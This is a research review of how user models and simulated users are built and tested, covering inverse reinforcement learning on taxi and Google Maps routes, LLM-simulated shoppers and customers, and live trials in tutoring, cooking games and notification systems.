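| Similarity of single features, averaged | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first three rows use principal component analysis to compress the data, and the ranges show how results varied with the number of components kept. Selecting by averaged feature similarity gave the best partner for driving and the worst for handover. Density did well on both tasks, but when Jiang and colleagues compressed the trajectories with a neural network instead, its regret for driving was between 0.44 and 0.61 in most settings. With so many combinations of score and compression and only two tasks, some were bound to look good by luck.

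The scores were also poor guides to realism. The simplest neural-network driver crashed in 63% of runs and the two random drivers in over 90%, while the formula-based drivers almost never crashed. Yet the first three models all matched the recordings better on averaged single features than any formula-based driver did. This is possible because a car can have a realistic mix of speeds and gaps and still hit the car in front.

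Policies did not always do best when trained with the same partners they were tested with. When Jiang and colleagues tested policies with IDM drivers, the policy trained with IDM drivers earned 26.9, less than the policies trained with either of the other two formulas or any of the three neural networks. They found similar cases in the handover task. They suggest that partners who behave badly may teach a policy to handle difficult situations. Difficulty alone isn't enough, though, because policies trained with the random drivers did poorly.

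These rewards also come from simulated partners. Five of the eight driver models in the final test were neural networks or random drivers, so the average favours policies that can cope with reckless traffic, which is much rarer on real motorways. The IDM result avoids this problem because IDM drivers hardly ever crash, but it covers only one kind of simulated driver. The study gives good reason not to choose a training partner by realism scores alone, but it cannot show which partner would produce the best policy for real roads.

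### Changing the simulated user changes the score

Researchers also use simulated users to evaluate systems, and a system's score then depends on which simulator they use. In *SimRec*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant based on a language model to search a catalogue, ask questions and recommend a product. A second language model played the shopper and explained what was wrong with each rejected product. It was given the task's requirements but not the correct product. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the language model behind the shopper and changed nothing else.

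| Model playing the shopper | Ranking quality of search results | Final recommendation correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.42% | 24.08% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34.41% | 22.42% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.93% | 26.42% |

The share of correct recommendations varied by 4.0 percentage points across simulated shoppers. Training the assistant had raised it by only 2.9 points, from 21.20% to 24.08%, so comparing two assistants would be unreliable if each had faced a different simulated shopper. Chance may account for some of the variation, because 4.0 points is only 36 of the test's 901 shopping requests.

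Zhang and colleagues caution that these results do not show which simulated shopper behaves more like real shoppers. A simulated shopper that explains every rejection unusually clearly would raise the assistant's score, whether or not real shoppers do the same.

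## Tests against real behaviour held back from training

Researchers can fit a user model to part of a log and score its predictions on the rest, which tests the model on real people without showing anyone a new system. These tests can only check predictions of behaviour, because a log contains no true reward to compare with the inferred one.

### Scoring and splitting the log

*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, distinguishes replay from rollout. In replay, the model predicts the next action in each recorded situation, and the test moves on to the next recorded situation even if the prediction was wrong. In a rollout, the model's own actions determine what it sees next, until the session ends.

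Replay can miss errors that matter. In the video app, where viewers choose to watch 80% of the time, a model that puts the figure at 85% scores almost as well as one with the correct figure. Both always predict that the viewer will watch, so both are right 80% of the time, and the average log-probability of the recorded choices is only 0.009 lower under the 85% model. In a rollout, though, that model's simulated viewers watch an average of 5.7 clips before leaving, while real viewers watch 4.

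A rollout soon departs from any recorded session, so researchers usually compare the simulated and real populations, for example by session length. But the populations can match even if the model is wrong about each individual.

The test score also depends on how researchers split the log. If they assign single choices to the training and test sets at random, the test set will contain choices from evenings that are partly in the training set. A model that has learned one viewer's taste for comedy that night will score well on these choices, but it won't have that information about a new viewer.

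| Test records | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Random choices or sessions | The model can predict known users in the same period |
| People absent from the training data | It can predict new users of the same product |
| A later period | Its predictions hold up for at least that long |
| A different version of the product | It can predict how people respond to that change |

Researchers can combine these splits. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides each user's history by date, with the first 70% for training and the last 20% for testing, and evaluates on held-out users. Islam's tests on tutoring data used one year's students to predict the next year's choices, so both the people and the period changed.

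Most of these tests reach only the second of the four demands on a user model, predicting new records from the same setting. A test on a different version of the product reaches the third, at least for that one change. None shows whether the model describes what people want, because a model with the wrong reward can still forecast well. Tran and colleagues similarly hold that, in travel data, withheld trips measure prediction only for the population, road network and actions recorded, and that checking a recovered reward requires either a real intervention or data whose true parameters are known.

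### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues presented the first version of the maximum entropy method and tested it on taxi drivers. They matched GPS records from 25 drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, to a map of over 300,000 road segments. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

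In this model, a state is a road segment and an action is a turn. The reward is a weighted sum of 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. A turn always leads to the road segment shown on the map, so this 2008 version's flaw in handling uncertain outcomes does not matter here. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

| Model | Share of distance matching the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matching |
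|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier IRL method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn choice rule from Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The fastest-route model, which was not fitted to the drivers' routes, correctly predicted 72% of the distance, presumably because many trips have one obvious route. Inferring drivers' preferences raised this by about six percentage points. The differences between the IRL methods were smaller but statistically significant.

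Ziebart and colleagues explain the gap between the last two rows with an example. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them share their first road. The turn-by-turn rule splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that doesn't share a road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third. On the withheld trips, the average log-probability was −6.85 under maximum entropy IRL and −7.91 under the turn-by-turn rule, so the typical recorded route was about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy IRL.

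The data was split by trip, so the same drivers almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets, and all 25 drove for a living. The test also can't confirm the individual weights in the fitted reward. For example, the reward includes a penalty equivalent to 1.4 seconds for every road segment, however short. Drivers may dislike routes made up of many small roads, or the penalty may account for something missing from the map, such as traffic lights.

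Predicting a route is easier when the destination is known. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) also used taxi data to predict the next turn and to infer the destination from the first part of a route. An app would need to infer the destination to warn drivers of a traffic jam without asking where they were going.

### What the Google Maps figure measures

The largest test of this kind is also about routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) modelled the world's roads as a decision process with 200 million states. According to Rawat and Rust, the reward had 360 million parameters and was trained on 110 million trips. The paper's main result is a 16–24% improvement in route quality.

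That figure is the relative increase in how often the model's best route exactly matches the driver's, compared with a hand-designed method that combines predicted travel time with penalties. The results below also include overlap, the number of road segments the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Test | Hand-designed method | IRL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving worldwide, exact match | 42.8% | 49.6% | 16% |
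| Driving worldwide, overlap | 69.1% | 72.1% | 4% |
| Two-wheelers in selected cities, exact match | 44.8% | 55.6% | 24% |
| Two-wheelers in selected cities, overlap | 71.5% | 75.9% | 6% |

Exact matches rose by about 7 percentage points for cars and 11 for two-wheelers. The model still misses the exact route on half of all car trips, though many of these misses may be small, since one different side street counts as a miss. The abstract calls the whole 16–24% range global, but the upper end comes from two-wheelers, for which Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data.

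Barnes and colleagues calculated the improvement by comparing predicted routes with recorded trips, not by observing how drivers responded to the new routes. They write that the learned rewards are used to serve online routing requests, but the figure doesn't show that anyone arrived sooner or was happier with the route.

The recorded trips also come from people who had navigation switched on. Many of them were presumably following the app's suggestions, so the log partly reflects what the app recommended, as a video app's log does. If a method like the hand-designed one produced those suggestions, the test would favour the hand-designed method, and the true gain could be larger than the measured one.

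Barnes and colleagues also introduced a faster algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning. Applying the softmax rule all the way to a distant destination takes a lot of computation, so their algorithm applies it for a fixed number of steps and assumes that the driver takes the best route from there. With one step, the algorithm uses Ramachandran and Amir's rule, in which only the current choice is imperfect. With unlimited steps, it is maximum entropy IRL.

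The choice between these rules made almost no difference to prediction accuracy. On car trips in the selected cities, with the most flexible reward, the exact-match rate was 49.9% for Ramachandran and Amir's rule, 50.1% for maximum entropy and 50.3% for the new algorithm. The form of the reward mattered much more, since a linear reward reached only 45.5% with the new algorithm. Even 110 million trips may therefore provide little evidence about which account of human choice is right, at least when models are scored on their single best route.

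Different scores can also favour different models. A neural-network reward matched 46.3% of routes exactly and had an average negative log-probability of 3.6, where lower is better. A sparse linear reward, in which only a few of the many terms apply to any one road, matched 49.3% but had a negative log-probability of 26.7. It would be better for suggesting a route but poor for simulating traffic, because it gives almost no probability to many of the routes people take. Combining the two rewards gave the best result on both scores.

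IRL also has a practical advantage over behaviour cloning in route planning. Which way to turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a cloned policy has to learn an action for every combination of road and destination. If both were stored as simple tables, the policy for 200 million road segments would need about 200 million times as many entries as the reward. With a reward, Google can score every road once, store the scores and use an ordinary route-finding program for each request. Barnes and colleagues avoided learning a policy for this reason, and their results include no cloned model.

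A reward that works for many destinations generalises at least a little, because each destination creates a slightly different decision process. Predicting what drivers will do when a bridge closes or a toll doubles is harder. Tran and colleagues reviewed the field up to August 2026 and found that evidence from real interventions, and from moving a model to a different road network, was still limited.

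### From routes to clicks

Inverse reinforcement learning has a shorter record with apps and displays. Li, de Rijke and colleagues fitted separate rewards to 1,135 museum sessions by children and 3,559 by adults, but they report no test on withheld sessions. They noticed that the weights on an object's place in the order were nearly equal for adults (0.62 to 0.66) and more varied for children (0.71 to 0.94), and suggested that most children look only at the first objects. Without withheld data or margins of error, it is hard to tell whether this difference is real. A simple check would be to fit each reward to half of its group's sessions and test whether the children's reward predicts the remaining children's sessions better than the adults' reward does.

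Much of the recent work on predicting what people do in apps uses language models as simulated users. Some researchers only prompt the model with a description of a person and ask what that person would do next. Others fine-tune it on recorded actions, which is behaviour cloning with a very large network.

Fine-tuning usually makes predictions of users' choices more accurate. *Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify which of five items a person had chosen, given the person's profile and history. Fine-tuning a small model on 1,024 such choices made it clearly more accurate, although two larger models still did better on a news dataset with prompting alone. Many of the datasets did not record what else had been on the screen, so the paper filled those lists with random items and items a recommender might have picked. A model can score well on such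 a list by ruling out the items that don't belong, even if it can't predict which of the options actually shown the person would choose.

None of the next three benchmarks includes an IRL model, so they can't show whether inferring a reward would predict people's behaviour better than cloning does. In the closest comparison, on Islam's tutoring data, adding an inferred reward to a method that already grouped students by strategy raised its score by only 0.004.

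### Single clicks and whole shopping trips

UserArena contains 64,729 sessions by 11,010 people on a large Asian shopping platform. It rebuilds the pages they saw, so a simulated shopper can scroll, open products, add them to the basket or leave. All of a person's sessions go to either training or testing, which means the test shoppers are always new. Zhao and colleagues score simulators at five levels:

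- Level 0 checks that the simulator's actions are possible on the current page.
- Level 1 uses replay to compare its next action with the recorded one.
- Level 2 uses rollouts to compare session lengths and what shoppers do after viewing a product.
- Level 3 compares behaviour within groups of shoppers, such as frequent buyers.
- Level 4 compares overall results, such as the share of sessions that end in a purchase.

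Every simulator in the main comparison uses the same small language model, so the differences come from how researchers prompt or train it. The table shows four of the nine simulators. Values in the two "gap" columns range from 0, when real and simulated shoppers have the same distribution, to 1, when the distributions don't overlap.

| Simulator | Next action correct (replay) | Gap in decisions after viewing a product | Error in mean number of actions | Gap in how sessions end |
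|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimUSER | 16.8% | 0.114 | 9.3 | 0.066 |
| STA | 29.0% | 0.025 | 1.8 | 0.152 |
| Customer-R1 | 31.1% | 0.195 | 2.9 | 0.281 |
| OPTD | 32.0% | 0.016 | 1.7 | 0.039 |

Customer-R1 predicts single actions almost as well as OPTD, but its complete sessions are much less realistic. SimUSER predicts single actions correctly only half as often as Customer-R1, but its mix of purchases and abandoned baskets is more realistic. A team that chose a simulator by replay accuracy could easily pick one that produces unrealistic sessions when it runs on its own.

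A simulator can also match a single overall result by luck. In tests that followed shoppers over several visits, a simulator called A/B Agent came closest to the real rate of adding viewed products to the basket. But 42% of its outputs in those tests were not valid actions, and its sessions ended in a pattern almost completely unlike the real one.

OPTD (On-Policy Trajectory Distillation) is Zhao and colleagues' own method. A large language model reads a complete recorded session and summarises what the shopper seemed to want, leaving out particular products and actions. The small model then proposes an action on one of the recorded pages. A frozen copy of the small model, which can also see the summary, rates each word of the proposal, and the small model learns from those ratings and from the recorded action. When the small model runs as a simulated shopper, it sees the shopper's history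 and the current page, but not the summary. The summary plays a similar role to an inferred reward. It is a language model's guess from the log and has the same ambiguity.

The benchmark's most demanding test compares simulators with a live experiment in which the platform tried two ways of ranking products on real customers. Zhao and colleagues split 10,000 simulated shoppers evenly between the two rankings and measured the difference in clicks per page view.

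| Simulator | Simulated effect divided by real effect |
|---|---|
| Small language model, no training | 0.004 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.19 |
| STA | 0.30 |
| OPTD | 0.71 |
| GPT-6-Sol, no training | 1.58 |
| GPT-6-Luna, no training | 2.15 |

All of them predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but the predicted sizes ranged from almost nothing to more than double the real effect. This is a rare case where the predicted effect of a change was checked against what customers did. However, the test covers only one pair of rankings and has no margins of error, and the training log may already include pages from one of those rankings. Switching between two rankings of the same products is also a small change compared with a redesign.

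### A recommender made worse on purpose

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a larger change. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes by chatting with an automated assistant, which produced 4,146 conversations. About a fifth of the shopping tasks went to a bad assistant, which was told to misread requests slightly, dwell on trivia and repeat questions, and which searched the catalogue with incomplete information. The average satisfaction score fell from 0.38 with the good assistant to 0.23 with the bad one, and frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16. People using the bad assistant were also less likely to find something they would buy, though that difference was not statistically significant.

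The main test is whether a simulator given data only from the good assistant reacts to the bad one as people did. Meshi and colleagues compared three simulators. The first had only written instructions, which included advice to quit if annoyed. The second also received the three most similar recorded conversations at each turn, and the third was a language model fine-tuned on the records. The figures below measure how far each simulator's behaviour with the bad assistant was from people's, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

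| Behaviour | Instructions only | With retrieved examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Number of words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Stating a preference | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |

Both simulators that used records of real shoppers behaved more like people than the one with instructions alone, on at least nine of the eleven behaviours measured. They also changed in the right direction, becoming more frustrated and accepting fewer recommendations. They still differed greatly from people on some behaviours, particularly the number of turns. When Meshi and colleagues compared two random samples of 300 conversations between people and the good assistant with each other, no distance was above 0.1.

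According to the paper's text, retrieved examples generalised better than fine-tuning on eight of the eleven behaviours, but in its table the fine-tuned simulator is the one closer to people on eight.

The tables also show that a simulator fine-tuned on conversations with both assistants was further from people's behaviour with the bad assistant, on eight of the eleven behaviours, than one trained without any conversations with that assistant. This is hard to explain, because training on people's reactions to bad service should have helped. Some of the differences may therefore come from chance variation between training runs, so it is less certain that the fine-tuned simulator had learned how people respond to a bad assistant.

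This test split the data by version of the system but not by person, since each participant had four tasks and many would have used both assistants. It also covered only one kind of bad service. The frustration figures need particular caution because simulated shoppers have no feelings to report, so a language model judged frustration from the text. Its judgements of real conversations had a correlation of only about 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports.

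None of the simulators produced conversations that passed as real. A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and a simpler one that used only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. Odd wording would not affect a recommender that uses only which products people accept, but an assistant that learns from conversations with these simulators could adapt to a style that real customers don't have.

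### Lifelike customers and lifelike results

Many teams use simulated users to measure how often an assistant succeeds, so simulated users should succeed and fail where real users do. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested whether they do, using 483 conversations in which people tried to complete airline or retail tasks with an automated support agent. People succeeded 61% of the time.

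Calibrated user embeddings (CUE) turns a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that describes how the person behaves and writes. A decoder converts the numbers into written instructions for a language model, which then plays the customer using those instructions and example messages from similar conversations in the training data. CUE can also generate new lists of numbers to create customers who aren't based on any particular person.

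They compared CUE with two other ways of giving the language model a personality, and with a simulator that was given only the task. These results are for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, one of the three language models they used.

| Simulator | How easily a judge told it from a person (lower is better) | Error in success rate | Error in share of failures caused by the customer | Agreement on which conversations succeeded |
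|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| RealUserSim | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| PPol | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| CUE | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.62 |

PPol's simulated customers seemed much more human than the simulator given only the task, but they gave a worse estimate of the agent's success rate. The share of failures that were the customer's fault was also off by 67 percentage points. Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that giving a simulated customer a personality can change how hard the task is or how cooperative the customer is, making the results less like those with real people. Jiang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in simulation, where the most realistic partners were not always the best for training a robot.

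CUE did best on all four measures here, but its advantage depended on the language model. With GPT 5.4 Mini, CUE and the simulator given only the task had the same error in the success rate, 0.09. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, CUE's error was higher, at 0.35 compared with 0.21.

The agreement scores in the last column average the accuracy for successes and for failures in a way that gives about 0.50 to a simulator that succeeds at random in 61% of conversations. CUE's 0.62 is only modestly better, even though CUE had the real person's complete conversation to work from.

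The test is also not a forecast, because it uses the complete conversation. Kantharuban and Mueller call the procedure replay, but it differs from replay in UserArena because the simulated customer has a new conversation, with instructions drawn from the record it is supposed to reproduce. They tried to remove information about the task and its outcome from the list of numbers, but could not guarantee that none remained. They acknowledge that the results don't show whether CUE can predict what someone will do next time. Testing that would require building the simulated customer from a person's first conversation and comparing it with that person's second.

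## Trials with people: laboratories, classrooms and live services

Held-out logs show whether a model can predict what people did under the old system. In a trial, researchers deploy the learned policy and record how people respond to situations the old system would not have given them. If researchers assign people to the old or new policy at random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance comes from the policy. Companies call this an A/B test. It is the strongest test of a counterfactual prediction because the change really happens.

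A good trial result doesn't prove that the model of the person is right. Suppose a recommender's action values are high for cookery clips, and its designers conclude that viewers like cookery. The app shows more cookery clips, and sessions get longer. Viewers may like cookery, or the clips may be shorter and easier to sit through. The trial confirms the forecast that more cookery clips would lengthen sessions, but the result would have been the same under either explanation.

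### A tutor that overrules its students

Islam ran a trial of two learned policies in an undergraduate computer science course in spring 2026. For homework, students used Pyrenees, the probability tutor that produced his logs. They took a first test, worked through twelve problems, and then took a final test and a second test whose problems had the same structure but looked different. Islam randomly assigned the students to three versions of the tutor.

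- In StuEDM, students chose how to do each problem, as in the logs: alone, with the tutor or from a worked example. The tutor overruled them whenever a policy trained by EDM disagreed. That policy had learned from 244 earlier students who chose freely, with more weight on those who learned more.
- StuCQL worked in the same way, but its policy came from CQL, which lowers the values of actions that are rare in the log. It had learned to maximise test gains from the logs of 2,716 students over 13 semesters.
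- The "Expert" version picked one of the three activities at random and gave students no say. Teaching experts had designed the activities, but no expert decided who should get which.

| | StuEDM | StuCQL | "Expert" (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis of scores | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| Final test | 90.8% | 84.2% | 84.6% |
| Second test | 94.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Normalised learning gain | 0.685 | 0.485 | 0.331 |
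| Hours of training | 1.52 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| Choices overruled | 28.2% | 66.7% | No choice offered |

The normalised gain is the improvement from first test to final test, divided by the largest possible improvement. All three groups learned a good deal. The StuEDM group did best on every measure of learning, but there is only weak evidence that this was not due to chance.

Of the 104 students who finished, 39 had used StuEDM, 39 StuCQL and 26 the random version. Islam excluded 35 who had full marks on the first test, because they had no room to improve. That left only 16 in the random group, so he added 11 students who had used an identical random version a year earlier. First-test scores in that earlier year group did not differ significantly from those in the 2026 group, but a comparison this small could easily miss a real difference, and the years may have differed in other ways.

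Tests comparing all three groups at once found no significant difference on any of the five learning measures (*p* = 0.084 to 0.204). Islam relies instead on one-sided tests of whether StuEDM did better, which halve the *p* value when it did. In these tests, StuEDM beat the random version on four of the five measures and StuCQL on one, the final test adjusted for first-test scores (*p* = 0.048). With two-sided tests, three of the four results against the random version would stay below 0.05, but the one against StuCQL would not. Because the five measures come from only two final tests, their agreement adds little evidence.

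One student in the random group had a normalised gain of −3, which can happen when someone with a nearly perfect first score scores a few marks lower the second time. Without that student, the group's mean would rise from 0.331 to about 0.46, and StuEDM's lead over the group would shrink by more than a third.

The record of overrides suggests a simpler explanation for whatever difference there was. StuCQL gave students a worked example for 77% of the problems and never let anyone work with the tutor, although students asked to 123 times. StuEDM made students solve 82% of the problems alone. It overruled 62 of the 65 requests to work with the tutor, although Islam credits it with preserving some variety. It overruled fewer choices overall than StuCQL largely because its students mostly chose to work alone.

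In effect, the trial compared solving problems to studying worked examples and to a random mix of the two. Practice at solving problems may well help on a problem-solving test, even if the policy knows little about each student. A fourth group that solved every problem alone would have shown whether the learned policy added anything beyond this practice. Islam takes StuEDM's longer training time as a sign of engagement, but solving a problem usually takes longer than reading a solution.

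The trial also showed how students react to being overruled, which a log of free choices cannot contain. The two groups chose similarly at the first problem where they had a choice. Over the next nine, StuEDM's students chose to work alone 63% of the time, compared with 42% for StuCQL's students, and asked to work with the tutor 15% of the time, compared with 32%. Islam's significance test overstates the certainty of this difference because it treats each student's nine choices as independent. But the gap is large, and it suggests that a policy trained on free choices starts to change those choices as soon as it intervenes.

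### Cooperation in a simulated kitchen

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soups. Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves become very good at this, but their strategies rely on a partner who plays the same way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a model of human players would help.

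The researchers recorded between 12 and 17 games between people in each of five kitchens in a cooking game, and split the records in two. They used one half to build a clone, a model that imitates human play, and then trained a program to cook alongside it by ordinary reinforcement learning. They built a second clone from the other half for testing. The program trained with the first clone did far better with the second than programs trained with copies of themselves or with a varied population of programs.

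Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of program. The clone-trained program scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-trained programs (*p* = 0.01) and the population-trained ones (*p* < 0.01).

The failures of the self-trained programs show what a human model can add. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-trained program used only the top pot. While its human partner filled the bottom pot, the program stood waiting for them to deliver soup from the top one. The clone-trained program had learned to use both pots.

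The lead was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapt to get a good result with an awkward partner, for instance by stepping out of its way, which the clone could not do. Tests with a simulated user that never adapts may therefore overestimate how much a better system will help.

They also consider another explanation, that a clone plays more erratically than a trained program, so a partner trained with it meets more kinds of situation. This might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. They think this explanation is unlikely because training with a varied population should have brought the same benefit and did not. The two kitchens where the lead disappeared were also the ones where the clone was a very poor model of people. Neither finding is conclusive, and five kitchens are too few to show that training with better clones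 produces better partners.

Errors in the clone did much more harm to a planning program, which calculated nearly the best moves assuming that its model of the partner was correct. The program did well when its model was the exact clone it played with, but it got stuck in loops when its model was the other clone, trained on different games by people in the same kitchen. The accuracy a user model needs therefore depends partly on how heavily the system relies on each prediction.

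Later work has pursued both explanations. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022), programs learned from recorded human games and then adapted to a live partner using only that person's actions. The best of the five types tested with people had also adapted well in offline tests. *BCR-DRL* (2024) reports that its training method raised scores even with a partner that acted largely at random. Such a partner is very unlike a person, so the result gives the variety explanation some support. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both partners and kitchens during training. It also checks whether the resulting program can predict its partner's next move, which would mean it had formed its own user model. Its tests include simulated stand-ins for people.

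### Learning to change what a partner does

The clone-trained program learned by playing the game, but Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used only recorded games. They also set a harder goal, getting a human partner to play differently. Their log had 20 ordinary games between people and five in which one player also had a private task of moving ingredients onto counters.

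The researchers then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup earned double points if the human delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. Nobody in the log had played for these bonuses, so the researchers recalculated the logged rewards under the new rules and trained a policy with CQL. Ten people played with this policy and with three other methods, for 30 games per method in each kitchen. The CQL policy scored higher than behavioural cloning, behavioural cloning of the ten best games, and a program trained in a simulator.

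In one game the policy put a plate on the counter beside its partner, who dropped an onion, picked up the plate and used it to serve the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that no logged game contained this manoeuvre. Logged players had left plates on counters and had picked up plates near them, and value learning combined the two behaviours. The policy's action values here contained a correct forecast of how a person would respond to something no player had deliberately tried.

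Hong and colleagues' evidence that people changed is that teams earned far more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This evidence is weak, because the first soup cannot be ready until the cooks have filled a pot and waited, and because people improve with practice. A second experiment has a much better check. A neural network condensed the partner's recent behaviour into eight numbers, which the policy used to decide when to intervene. The policy blocked the partner's way to the onions and went back to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes.

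With people, this policy scored higher than cloning, plain CQL and two methods that also used the partner's past behaviour. All the methods scored about the same with a scripted partner that fetched onions whatever happened. The policy was therefore no better at its own part of the job, and its advantage with people came from changing what they did. The evidence is limited to the same ten people and a very simple game.

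The method would work equally well for a goal the partner does not share. Hong and colleagues point to recommender systems, where influencing people in pursuit of the wrong objective can waste their time.

### Starting from somebody else's log

*Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests whether one person's log can help an interface learn to assist another person. Twelve people steered a dot through simulated rooms with eye movements captured by a webcam. The default interface moved the dot left, right, up or down according to where the person looked. The learned interface, ORBIT, trained first on 1,200 recorded attempts by one expert, the paper's first author, and then on each participant's successes and failures.

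ORBIT builds on implicit Q-learning and adds a network that infers from the sequence of gaze signals where the user is trying to go. In tests with simulated gaze, this addition raised the success rate from 28.5% to 95.2%. Cloning all the recorded attempts reached 72.5%, and cloning only the successful ones reached 90.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from ignoring the failures.

For the twelve participants, ORBIT began to outperform the default interface after about 100 attempts, or half an hour. For the expert who had supplied the log, it did so in fewer than 20 attempts, and the success rate rose to 100%. Participants whose gaze signals resembled the expert's also benefited more. *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* therefore shows fairly directly how much a mismatch between the logged person and the new one reduces the benefit, and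 that half an hour of live use can make up for it on a simple task.

Participants who struggled with the default interface gained the most from ORBIT, while some who were already good with the default did slightly worse. Each participant made 200 attempts with ORBIT but only 100 with the default, so some of ORBIT's later lead may come from extra practice. No participant tried a version that started without the log. In simulation, 500 attempts without it produced a success rate of only 17.9%.

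### Recommendations and notifications

Live services can test a policy on millions of people. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) published an early example, a YouTube recommender that learned from the logs of previous recommenders and chose among millions of videos. They used importance sampling to correct for differences between the old policies and the new one, and report that the method worked in simulations and several live experiments. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to whole sessions but limits how many importance weights it multiplies together.

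*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how Facebook used Horizon, its reinforcement learning platform, to decide whether to send a notification. Facebook trained the first policy only on the old system's log. It then deployed the policy to a fraction of users, with some random exploration, and retrained it every day on the data it produced. A controller kept the number of notifications close to the old level, so the policy could not succeed just by sending more.

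LinkedIn had deployed a CQL policy for notifications by 2022. In *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a Decision Transformer against it as a replacement. A Decision Transformer is a form of behaviour cloning that takes the outcome into account. It learns to predict the logged action from the user's recent history and the rewards that followed. After training, engineers set a high target reward, around the 70th percentile, and the model outputs the action that tended to accompany such rewards in the log.

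Two other, larger tests compare reinforcement learning with a control group. *RecoMind* (2025) covers a video platform, and *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) covers the Chinese company Kuaishou and its app Kwai.

| Service | Compared with | Scale | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn notifications | The CQL policy in use | 2% of users for a week | Sessions +0.72%, notifications −1.68% |
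| Video platform | A policy that looks one step ahead | 40 million users | Videos watched +8.85%, watches of 10 seconds or more +15.81% |
| Kwai live streams | Control group | Over 20 million users in the new group, July to October 2024 | Revenue +38.64% |
| Kuaishou short videos | Control group | 20% of users in the new group, November to December 2024 | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |

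The sizes of the effects are not comparable, because they depend on what each new system replaced. LinkedIn's policy was compared with one that engineers had tuned for years. The video platform's policy was compared with a rule that recommended whatever the viewer was most likely to save next, ignoring the rest of the session. This second comparison is useful because it isolates the benefit of looking ahead.

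LinkedIn's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the Decision Transformer received over ten times as many input features as the CQL policy. Ocejo and colleagues tried giving CQL more features too, but training became unstable. They also found that CQL could produce very different policies from the same data, so a team had to train and compare many candidates. These problems are good reasons for a company to switch, even if CQL might have done as well with the same features.

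For Kuaishou, even a 0.02% gain in retention counts as highly significant, and the paper says it means millions of additional active users. That number seems too high, since 0.02% of a billion people is 200,000.

### How well logs predicted live results

The Decision Transformer matched the logged action 96.7% of the time on users held out from training. This measures how well it copies the CQL policy that made those decisions, and a perfect copy would have changed nothing for users. LinkedIn's engineers ran a more useful check in a series of live tests, where they repeatedly raised the model's target click reward. The real click rate rose each time, so the model had at least learned whether its actions would increase or decrease clicks.

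Facebook used automatic off-policy estimates to choose which notification policies to test live. The chosen policies at first performed only about as well as the old system, and improved only as they gathered their own data. *RecoMind* reports that its live results confirmed its offline ones, but this shows only that they agreed in direction in a single comparison. Simulated shoppers in the UserArena benchmark also correctly predicted the direction of a live effect, but their estimates of its size were often far off.

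The best published figures on effect size come from Netflix, whose homepage consists of rows of titles. The company can remove a row for some users and measure the lost engagement. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) instead estimates this loss from logged data. It uses a version of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights, limits extreme probabilities and requires at least 100 observations of each row. Across 11 live tests, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses.

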